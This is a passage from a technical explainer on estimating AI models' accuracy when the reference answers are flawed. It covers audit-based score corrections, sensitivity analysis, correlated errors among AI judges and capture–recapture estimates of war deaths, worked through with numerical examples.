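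Comparing two models on the same wars also cancels reference error. Suppose a second model answers 9,000 for the well-covered wars in the running example and 4,500 for the thinly covered ones. Its measured effect is 0.051, against −0.236 for the first model. The difference, 0.288, equals the difference between their true effects, 0.693 and 0.405. The evaluator can therefore conclude that poor coverage lowers the second model's answers more than the first's, but not how much it lowers either's.

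If none of these designs is possible, the evaluator should at least measure the factor with a source that wasn't used to make the reference. For coverage, this could be the total number of articles, not divided by ACLED's event count, or the number of foreign reporters in the country. This prevents one error from entering both sides of the comparison, but the evaluator would still have to estimate the reference effect and add it back.

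## Correcting scores with a small set of better answers

An evaluator can also use the better answers from an audit to correct a model's score, even if they cover only a few hundred items out of thousands. Which correction works depends mainly on whether the model's errors are related to the errors in the answer key.

### When the key's errors are unrelated to the model's

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then

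accuracy = (agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

In an earlier example, an answer key with 10% wrong answers lowered a model's scores from 90% and 70% to 82% and 66%. The formula recovers the true scores: (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90 and (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70. For open-ended questions, where two wrong answers rarely match, the evaluator can instead divide the model's rate of agreement with the key by the share of reference answers that are right.

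The correction makes the score less precise. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many items with unreliable labels give the same margin of error as one item with a perfect label, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. For a model with 90% accuracy, it is about 2.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong, but about 16 when 30% are wrong.

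The formula can also give impossible results, which are useful because they can reveal that the model and the key share errors. If 30% of the key is wrong and the model agrees with it on 85% of items, the corrected accuracy is (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 137.5%. Even a perfect model would agree with this key on only 70% of items. The model and the key must therefore both be wrong on at least 15% of items, so the model's accuracy is at most 85%.

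A plausible result doesn't rule out shared errors, though. With the same key, 66% agreement gives a corrected accuracy of 90%, but if the model had copied two thirds of the key's errors, its true accuracy would be only 56%.

Rogan and Gladen published a more general correction in 1978, which allows the key to misjudge right and wrong answers at different rates:

accuracy = (agreement + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

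Here *q*₁ is the share of the model's right answers that the key counts as right, and *q*₀ is the share of its wrong answers that the key counts as wrong. Both rates can be estimated by auditing the model's own answers, and they then reflect any errors the model shares with the key.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to 65,704 pairs of remarks from different reviewers of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 labelled each pair as similar or dissimilar. In a check of 164 pairs, it correctly labelled 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones, so it would label about 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. When it labelled fewer than that as similar, the formula gave a negative share of similar pairs, which the researchers replaced with zero. A slightly negative share may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one is a warning like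 the 137.5%, so evaluators should publish the original value too.

The researchers also had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for all the pairs. This assumption can fail badly when errors depend on the stakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers posts that break a platform's rules. If the posts that reach the most people are also the hardest to judge, error rates from a convenient sample will give the wrong correction. The problem is worse when violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, a labeller that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will overstate the share of posts that break the rules by 90%.

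### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids assumptions about how the key goes wrong. The evaluator scores the model on every item with the cheap key, then scores a random audit sample with both the key and the better answers. The corrected score is

average cheap score + average of (better score − cheap score) in the audit sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few careful measurements. For averages, they note, it is the same as the difference estimator, a long-established tool for surveys. Its 95% margin of error is

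1.96 × √(*D*² / *n* + *C*² / *N*)

where *D* is the standard deviation of the differences among the *n* audited items, and *C* is the standard deviation of the cheap scores among the *N* other items.

Suppose a model agrees with the key on 80% of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Reviewers find better answers to another 400 questions drawn at random from the same source. They discover that 24 of the model's right answers had counted as wrong and 8 of its wrong answers had counted as right. The average difference is (24 − 8) / 400, or 4 points, so the corrected accuracy is 84%. The variance of the differences is 32/400 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the margin is

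1.96 × √(0.0784 / 400 + 0.16 / 10,000) = 0.029

The model's accuracy is therefore 84%, give or take 2.9 points. If we used only the 400 audited questions, the margin would be 3.6 points, and reducing it to 2.9 would take about 230 more audited questions.

A very bad key can make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. For the key with 30% wrong answers and the model that agreed with it 85% of the time, an audit of 400 questions might find 90 wrong model answers that had counted as right and 30 right ones that had counted as wrong. The average difference is then −15 points, which gives an accuracy of 70% instead of 137.5%. But the margin of error is 5.2 points, compared with 4.5 from the audit alone.

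*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the scores from the answer key. At a weight of 0, the evaluator uses only the audit, and at 1, the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight is about 0.65 for the first key and 0.23 for the second.

| Method | Margin, key 8% wrong | Margin, key 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample alone | 3.6 points | 4.5 points |
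| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 3.4 points | 25 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 points | 5.2 points |
| The same with the best weight | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |

Rogan and Gladen's correction does so poorly with the second key because *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is only 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies any sampling error by about seven. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. The figures in the last row of the table are slightly optimistic, since an evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the audit.

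The evaluator can also solve the margin formula for the number of audited questions. Reducing the first model's margin to 2 points would take about 890 audited questions using the key, or 1,290 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides similar formulas for other kinds of study, along with a free software package, pppower, that applies them.

An evaluator can't correct every model's score by the same number of points, because some models may share more of the key's errors than others. But the evaluator can reuse the better answers to score any number of models, because those answers depend only on the questions. Human judgments of free-form answers, such as essays, can't be reused this way, since each new model produces new answers to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that Rogan and Gladen's error rates can carry over to a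 new model only if the LLM judge makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's answers.

### Correcting the effect of coverage

The same method can correct a test of whether a model does worse where the reference is worse. In the running example, better coverage appeared to change the model's answers by −0.236 on a log scale, because coverage had raised the reference by 0.642. An audit can estimate this increase in the reference.

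Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 events in each group of wars, and the measured errors within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. Investigators then establish better death tolls for 50 more events in each group, where the reference errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If their estimate of the reference effect is 0.642, the corrected effect is 0.405, with a margin of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3² / 50 + 2 × 0.5² / 1,000) = 0.126

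Better coverage therefore raises the model's answers by a factor of about 1.5, plausibly between 1.3 and 1.7. The evaluator now gets the direction right after investigating only 100 events.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this idea to regressions, where coverage can be a number and the analysis can include other variables. They showed that using cheap labels directly can seriously bias a regression even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right. In its simplest form, their method gives every item an adjusted reference answer:

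adjusted answer = cheap answer + (*R* / *π*) × (better answer − cheap answer)

*R* is 1 if reviewers audited the item and 0 if they didn't, and *π* is the probability, set by the evaluator, that the item would be chosen for audit. The evaluator then runs the regression with the adjusted answers.

For example, suppose the reference records five events at half their true death tolls, so that each is 0.693 too low on a natural log scale. The evaluator gives each event a one-in-five chance of an audit, and reviewers happen to audit one. Its adjustment is 0.693 / 0.2 = 3.47, and the other four get none, so the average adjustment is 0.693, exactly the amount missing. The audited event's adjusted toll is far too high, at 32 times the recorded one, so the adjusted figures are useful only when averaged over many events.

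Because the evaluator divides by the known audit probability, the adjustments are correct on average at every level of coverage, even if the reference error varies with coverage. The evaluator can therefore audit thinly covered wars more heavily without biasing the result. But if reviewers check whichever events have good documents, the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities, and the audited records will probably be better than the rest. If nobody can investigate a region, *π* is zero there and the method can't correct its records.

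### Dividing an audit budget

Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a fixed budget so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. The number of audits in each group should be proportional to

number of items × stakes per item × standard deviation ÷ √(cost of one audit)

The standard deviation depends on what the audit measures. For the key's error rate, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the key's answers in the group that are wrong. For correcting a model's score, it is the standard deviation of the differences between the model's scores against the better answers and its scores against the key.

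Suppose the key from the earlier audit example were ten times as large, with 9,000 routine items (2% wrong) and 1,000 high-stakes items (30% wrong), and each high-stakes item counted ten times as much as a routine one. The evaluator has the budget for 200 audits, and an audit costs the same in either group. The rule gives 9,000 × 1 × 0.14 = 1,260 for the routine items and 1,000 × 10 × 0.458 = 4,580 for the high-stakes ones, so about 78% of the audits should go to the high-stakes items.

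| How to divide 200 audits | Routine | High-stakes | Margin for the error rate weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of items | 180 | 20 | 10.6 points |
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| By the rule | 43 | 157 | 4.3 points |

Dividing the audits equally is almost as good as following the rule, and doesn't require knowing the error rates in advance. An evaluator who wants the extra precision can first audit about 30 items in each group, then use those results to divide the rest. Every group should still get some of the remaining audits, even if its first 30 items had no errors.

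The best way to divide the audit depends on its purpose. If the evaluator wants to compare the two groups rather than produce one overall score, the rule no longer includes the number of items or the stakes. For Rogan and Gladen's correction, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) divides the audit among types of response to narrow the confidence interval.

### Two recent applications

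An evaluator can also use the audit to build a better answer key instead of correcting a score. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines AI and expert labels so that, with 95% probability, no more than 5% of the labels are wrong. An AI model first labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample, which shows how many errors would remain if they relabelled only the items above a given uncertainty threshold. The method picks a threshold that keeps errors within the limit, and experts label every item above it.

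The saving depends on the AI model. For the political bias of news articles, where GPT-4o's labels were wrong 38% of the time, the method saved 14% of the expert labels. For ImageNet photographs, where an image classifier was wrong 22% of the time, it saved 60%. Trusting a model's stated confidence alone was riskier. When experts labelled only the global warming headlines for which GPT-4o gave an uncertainty of at least 10%, they saved 63% of the work but left 10% of the labels wrong. The saving on news articles rose from 14% to 42% when Candès and colleagues sent each article to whichever of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed more suitable.

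The guarantee applies to the average, so it doesn't protect high-stakes items. In a key with 10,000 items, a 5% error rate allows 500 wrong labels, and all of them could fall among the 1,000 high-stakes items. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the method separately to each group. The guarantee also depends on the expert labels being correct. For ImageNet, Candès and colleagues used the collection's own labels as the expert labels, and these contain the errors described earlier.

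The other application concerns when to stop testing a system before release. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. They tried their method on records of AI agents helping people write software, and stopped once they could be 95% confident that this chance was below 10%.

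| How they labelled failures | True labels needed | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Cheap labels with prediction-powered inference | 896 | 8,943 |
| Cheap labels with a version of Candès and colleagues' method | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Prediction-powered inference reduced the number of true labels by 71% but required almost three times as many sessions. This saves money only if a true label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session. The version of Candès and colleagues' method that was tested needed more true labels and more sessions than labelling everything, although Li and colleagues tested only simple implementations. The "true" labels came from an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic better than it measures the agents' failures.

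The method requires every true failure to have some chance of being audited, including failures in sessions that the cheap labeller marks as successful. Otherwise the labeller could miss one kind of failure every time and the testers would never find out. Li and colleagues also point out that their method ignores how serious a failure is. A deleted database counts the same as a minor bug, so a low chance of new failures doesn't mean a low risk of serious harm.

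### Comparing two models

Errors in the reference answers often matter less for comparing models than for estimating how accurate each one is. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. An automatic tool produces the reference labels, which match human ones for 84% of the running times and 82% of the memory uses that people checked. A gap of a few points between two models may still be meaningful, even though 16% to 18% of the checked labels disagree with the human ones.

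But a wrong label affects every model's score, so much of its effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. Chambon and colleagues tested this by repeatedly changing about 15% of the labels. When they randomly changed running-time labels and graded all the models with the same altered labels, the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 0.57 points. When they graded each model with its own set of altered labels, the standard deviation was 1.52 points. Across six such tests, treating the errors as independent overstated the uncertainty of the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

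The order of the models also changed little, with at most three of the 45 or 66 pairs swapping places in most tests. The exception was a test in which Chambon and colleagues lowered the memory labels by one category, which reversed nine of 66 pairs. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5% while every other model's fell, because 60% of its mistakes were already one category too low. Wrong labels can therefore favour a model whose mistakes resemble the errors in the labels, even if the model has never seen those labels.

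The risk is greater when models have learned from labels with the same mistakes. Chambon and colleagues cite a study of such image classifiers by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. The smaller ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the test contained enough previously mislabelled images with corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning the labellers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly.

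If a model shares enough of the key's errors, it can rank above a better model. Suppose 30% of the key is wrong. A perfect model scores 70%. A model that repeats half of the key's errors and gets everything else right scores 85%, so it looks 15 points better than the perfect model when it is 15 points worse. Subtracting one score from the other removed reference error from the signed errors in death tolls, but it doesn't help here because reference errors don't cancel in the same way when answers only count as right or wrong.

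Reviewers can compare the two models with fewer checks by auditing only the questions on which the models' answers differ. When the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the question can't affect the gap between them. Suppose two models differ on 1,500 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and reviewers audit a random 300 of the 1,500. If the first model is right on 60% of those, it is about 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 3 points more accurate overall, give or take 1.7 points. If reviewers had drawn the 300 from all 10,000 questions, the margin of error would have been 4.4 points. This method doesn't show how accurate either model is, but it works no matter how many errors the models share with the answer key.

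### Where better answers come from

All these methods treat the audit's answers as true. If those answers are only somewhat better than the reference, the correction will be incomplete. In the thinly covered wars of the running example, the reference gave 5,000 deaths when 10,000 people had died. If investigators found 8,000 of those deaths, and every death in the well-covered wars, the corrected effect of coverage would have the right sign but less than half its true size (0.18 instead of 0.405).

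Panels of experts are the most common source of better answers, but they aren't always more accurate than the system under test. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) found that both email users and independent adjudicators made more labelling errors than the best spam filters. Using their labels to correct such a filter's score could make the score less accurate. Experts may also disagree about which reference answers need correcting. Chambon and colleagues report that when Gema and colleagues had experts recheck the exam questions in MMLU, agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.96. A panel is more useful when it has information that the people who made the answer key lacked, such as a patient's full medical history.

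Later evidence can supply that information. Later scans may reveal whether a doubtful X-ray showed early disease, and a truth commission may name victims whom no journalist reported. But doctors tend to order more scans for patients who already look ill, and commissions depend on witnesses who survived and are willing to speak. The cases with later answers are therefore rarely a random sample, and the evaluator usually doesn't know how likely each case was to get a later answer. It is safer to draw the audit sample first and then look for later evidence on every case in it.

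Experiments rely less on opinion, though *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* points out that sensors pick up noise and laboratory results aren't always definitive. Two experimental structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.36 on the measure Candès and colleagues use, so an AI prediction that differs from one of them by that much isn't necessarily wrong. Experiments can also miss the case that matters. BigO(Bench)'s tool finds a program's running time by running it on larger and larger inputs. The labels are meant to describe the worst case, but some programs are slow only on unusual inputs that the tool doesn't test, so the labels can be too low.

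For mathematics, the best source is a proof that a computer has checked step by step. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to translate the original question into formal language, and the translation can be wrong. If it assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, the computer will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. Evaluators should therefore have someone who has not seen any model's answer compare each formal statement with the original question.

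## What can be concluded when no better answers exist

Sometimes an evaluator can't get better answers even for a small audit sample. Everyone who saw a massacre may be dead, or a patient with a doubtful X-ray may never have come back. The evaluator can still draw some conclusions, but each depends on an assumption about the errors in the reference answers. Conclusions that need weaker assumptions are harder to dispute, so it makes sense to try those first.

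### Limits on accuracy

An evaluator who knows roughly what share of an answer key is wrong, but not which answers, can still set limits on a model's accuracy. At worst, the model repeats every error in the key, and its accuracy is its rate of agreement with the key minus the key's error rate. At best, it answers all those questions correctly, and its accuracy is its rate of agreement plus the error rate. If a model agrees with 90% of a key that is 10% wrong, its accuracy is between 80% and 100%. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, proves that limits of this kind are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

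The best case is impossible when the model's agreement with the key and the key's error rate add up to more than 100%. For example, if a model agrees with 85% of a key that is 30% wrong, the sum is 115%. As explained earlier, the model and the key must then both be wrong on at least 15% of items, so the model's accuracy is between 55% and 85%. In all such cases, the upper limit on accuracy is 200% minus the sum.

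Assuming that the model repeats at least half of the key's errors often narrows the range of possible accuracy. Such a model gains at least as many points from those errors as it loses, so its accuracy can't exceed its agreement with the key. Obradović considers a similar assumption plausible for two medical tests that use the same kind of swab. It is also plausible for a model that learned from the same news reports the key is based on.

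| Agreement | Share of key wrong | Possible accuracy | If the model repeats at least half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 85% to 95% | 85% to 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% to 100% | 80% to 90% |
| 85% | 30% | 55% to 85% | 55% to 85% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% to 90% | 30% to 60% |

The limits can be narrow enough to rule out the original score. BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, appeared to miss 15.4% of infected people when its makers compared it with a laboratory test. Obradović assumed that the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The laboratory test then finds 90 of every 100 infected people, and the rapid test finds about 76 of those 90. The rapid test was seldom positive when the laboratory test was negative, so it finds at most about four of the other ten. It therefore misses between 20% and 23.9% of infected people.

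Without an audit, the evaluator can still use disagreement between labellers to estimate a minimum error rate for the answer key. If two people disagree on 20% of yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they may both be wrong on items where they agree.

The evaluator can assume several error rates for the reference answers and recalculate the system's accuracy under each. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* does this for software that detects strokes on brain scans, assuming that the radiologists who supplied the reference found 95%, 97% or 99% of strokes. But its formula also assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the radiologists', and both could easily miss a faint stroke. The evaluator can avoid this second assumption by finding the lowest and highest possible accuracy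 across all plausible error rates, although the resulting range is wider.

### When the limits still rank two models

If two models' scores differ by more than twice the key's error rate, their ranges of possible true accuracy can't overlap. When 5% of the key is wrong, scores of 90% and 78% give ranges of 85% to 95% and 73% to 83%, so the first model is better. Scores of 90% and 82% give overlapping ranges, so either model could be better.

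Competing models rarely differ by so much, but a smaller lead can be convincing if the key's errors are random. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why the more accurate model on yes-or-no questions still has the higher expected score when random errors affect less than half of the key.

If the errors may not be random, the evaluator can calculate how unevenly two models would have to share them to reverse the ranking. For yes-or-no questions,

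true gap = measured gap − 2 × (*y*₁ − *y*₂)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the shares of all items on which the first and second models repeat an error in the key. A three-point lead disappears if the first model repeats errors on 1.5% more of the items than the second. This is impossible if only 1% of the key is wrong. If 10% is wrong, it happens when the first model repeats 35% of the errors and the second repeats 20%. The evaluator should therefore ask whether either model learned from the source of the key. None of the models that Chambon and colleagues compared had trained on BigO(Bench)'s automatic labels, which makes a large difference less likely there.

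### How much reference error would reverse a finding

The same reasoning applies to tests of coverage. In the running example, better coverage appeared to change the model's answers by −0.236 on a natural-log scale. The true effect is this figure plus the effect of coverage on the reference, so it would be positive if the reference effect exceeded 0.236. Since *e*^0.236 is about 1.27, the finding reverses if the share of deaths recorded in the reference is more than 1.27 times as large for well-covered wars as for thinly covered ones, for example 96% compared with 75%.

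The evaluator can calculate this threshold, called a tipping point, without knowing either share, but then has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimate that records capture just over 60% of fatal incidents with few deaths and about 75% of large ones, a ratio of nearly 1.25. The opinions of UCDP's coders imply a ratio of about 1.3 between events with 1,000 recorded deaths and events with 10. Both ratios concern the size of an event rather than its press coverage, but they show that differences this large are realistic, so the evaluator shouldn't conclude that better coverage lowers the model's answers.

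Sampling error makes the finding weaker still. With 100 events per group, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.375 to −0.098. A reference effect of 0.098, or a ratio of 1.10, would be enough to make the interval include zero, so the evaluator should report this second threshold too.

The direction of a finding matters as much as its size. If the measured effect had been +0.236, reference error could explain it only if the reference recorded a smaller share of deaths in well-covered wars than in others, which is unlikely. If the reference records a larger share in those wars, as one would expect, the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

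VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give a similar rule for binary outcomes. Suppose an answer key marks a model wrong on 30% of questions about thinly covered wars and 15% of questions about well-covered ones, a ratio of 2. If coverage has no real effect on the model's error rate, the key must be at least twice as likely on thinly covered wars to mark correct answers wrong, to mark incorrect answers wrong, or both. If neither ratio could exceed 1.5, and the model isn't actually better on thinly covered wars, its true error rate there is at least 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times its rate on well-covered ones.

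Even when the threshold is reached, the key may explain only part of the difference. Suppose the key marks 3% of correct answers about well-covered wars as wrong and 12% of those about thinly covered wars, four times the rate, and also marks every wrong answer as wrong. A model that is actually wrong on 12% of both would appear wrong on 15% and 23%, a ratio of only about 1.5. The rule is useful for dismissing weak objections, but assessing a strong one requires a full calculation.

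### Inferring the truth from several imperfect sources

If several sources answer the same questions, a *latent-class model* can estimate how accurate each one is even when the true answers are unknown, by treating the truth as a hidden (latent) variable. Dawid and Skene published a widely used version in 1979 for observers who classify the same cases. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if researchers use both in two populations with different rates of disease and each test has the same error rates in both populations.

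These models work because accurate sources tend to agree. Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions. Each does better than a coin toss and is equally likely to err whether the truth is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Then

accuracy of source 1 = ½ + ½ √((2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1))

where *a*₁₂ is the share of questions on which sources 1 and 2 agree, and so on. If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, each factor is 0.64, the square root is 0.8 and each source is 90% accurate.

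The model can fail because it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three sources give the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, and each errs independently on 11.3% of the rest. Each source is then only 80% accurate, but every pair still agrees on 82% of questions. If yes and no are equally common in both groups of questions, the data are identical to those from three sources that are 90% accurate and err independently. The model therefore reports 90% for all three sources in both cases, and more questions won't reveal the mistake.

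*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test detects 80% of typhoid cases and the reference detects 50%, with no false alarms. If their results among sick patients have a correlation of 0.4, the test appears to detect 96% of cases when measured against the reference, because the two tend to detect and miss the same patients.

Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but the data may be too limited to estimate them. Three yes-or-no results can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions. The basic model already has seven unknowns: the share of cases where the truth is yes, and two error rates for each source. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes this problem for a bowel cancer test that patients take twice. To make the model solvable, the reviewers assumed the test has the same error rates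 both times and that its errors are unrelated to the reference's.

Using a third imperfect test only where the first two disagree doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves the errors they share uncorrected. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts usually advise against this approach because it gives biased estimates.

### Why several AI judges are not separate sources

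AI judges are cheap, so an evaluator may be tempted to use several as the sources in a latent-class model. But their errors are often correlated. A common way to express the loss of information is

equivalent number of independent judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to several panels.

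| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Across all 1,000 items, Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%), though it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

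Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Two models with no known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

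Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Hossain and colleagues found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as independent made one system look significantly better when a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

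Some of the measured correlation between judges' errors may come from wrong reference labels, because every judge that correctly rejects a wrong label is marked as making an error on the same item. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge then appears to be right about 92% of the time, and the apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges scored between 91% and 93%, so wrong labels could explain part of their correlation of 0.56. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many real errors that the result is weak evidence about the frontier judges.

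Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the correlation between AI systems' errors. When Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Those errors were measured against real outcomes, though a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

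An evaluator should treat a panel of AI judges as one source and look for others with different information, such as hospital records or interviews. These other sources matter even more when the system under test is also a language model, because it may make the same mistakes as the judges and be scored as correct.

AI judges can still help find questions worth checking. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models' answers to MMStar, a test of image understanding. On 134 of its 1,500 questions, all usable answers agreed with each other but differed from the answer key. The paper calls these only candidate errors, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance.

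### Estimating deaths that no list contains

For war deaths, the sources are often lists of names. Capture–recapture, the method behind one of the Gaza estimates described earlier, is simplest with two lists. If they are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the share of all deaths on the first. This gives

total deaths = (names on list 1 × names on list 2) / names on both

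The biologist C. G. J. Petersen used this formula in 1896 to estimate how many young plaice swam into a Danish fjord. *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026) uses modern methods derived from it to estimate how many people died in the killings in Guatemala between 1978 and 1995.

The Recovery of Historical Memory project (REMHI), the Commission for Historical Clarification (CEH) and the International Center for Human Rights Investigations (CIIDH) each collected names of the dead. REMHI named 20,925 people, CEH 24,897 and CIIDH 8,242. Together they named 47,803 different people, 393 of whom are on all three lists. REMHI and CEH have 4,336 names in common, so the formula gives 20,925 × 24,897 / 4,336, or about 120,000 deaths.

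| Pair of lists | Names on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| REMHI and CEH | 4,336 | 120,000 |
| CEH and CIIDH | 1,291 | 159,000 |
| REMHI and CIIDH | 1,027 | 168,000 |

If all three lists were independent, these estimates would be close to one another. An estimate is too low when two organisations tend to reach the same families, because their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and too high when they work in different areas, because the lists overlap less. The table suggests that CIIDH reached different victims from the other two, or that REMHI and CEH reached many of the same ones. If researchers matching names missed 5% of the true matches between two lists, that would also make the estimate about 5% too high.

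Hjort first assumed the three lists were independent, which gave an estimate of 138,576 deaths but fitted the overlaps between them badly. The preferred model allows for more names than independence would predict on CIIDH's list alone and on all three lists. It gives an estimate of 127,314 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 124,341 to 130,415.

This interval is probably too narrow. Hjort chose the model from 28 of the same kind because it fitted best, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice. A simpler model gave 122,812, which is outside the interval. More fundamentally, about 79,500 of the estimated deaths are on no list, and the names on the lists can't show whether those deaths follow the same pattern. Villages where nobody survived to give a name could be missing from all three lists.

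Zens and Sigman estimated deaths among migrants crossing the central Mediterranean. They used the Missing Migrants Project, a database that recorded 1,562 fatal incidents and 25,712 people dead or missing between 2014 and 2025. They grouped the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model divides incidents into hidden types with different death tolls and chances of being reported, which allows for some dependence between the sources. Under this model, the true number of deaths is between 31,922 and 41,413 with 95% probability.

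Zens and Sigman say they can't test all the assumptions behind this range. If journalists repeat official reports more often than the model allows for, the estimate is too low. The project's staff may also stop noting sources once they have confirmed an incident, which would hide some of the overlap. Zens and Sigman expect this to lower their estimate of incidents, but say it could bias their estimate of deaths in either direction.

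An evaluator could use these estimates to score a model's answer about the total number of deaths in Guatemala or the Mediterranean, but not its answer about one village or shipwreck, because the estimates don't show where the missing deaths happened. Hjort's total is 2.7 times the number of named dead, but multiplying every village's count by 2.7 would inflate complete records and still leave out villages with no recorded deaths. In the Mediterranean study, all the estimated missing deaths belong to incidents absent from the database, so the method gives no reason to change the toll of a recorded shipwreck.

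Totals for groups of events can still help with a tipping-point analysis. Suppose an evaluator estimates from overlapping lists that the reference records 80% of deaths in well-covered regions and 50% in thinly covered ones. The ratio is 1.6, well above the tipping point of 1.27 in the running example. The evaluator could conclude that the measured effect of coverage has the wrong sign, provided that the assumptions behind the estimates hold in both groups.
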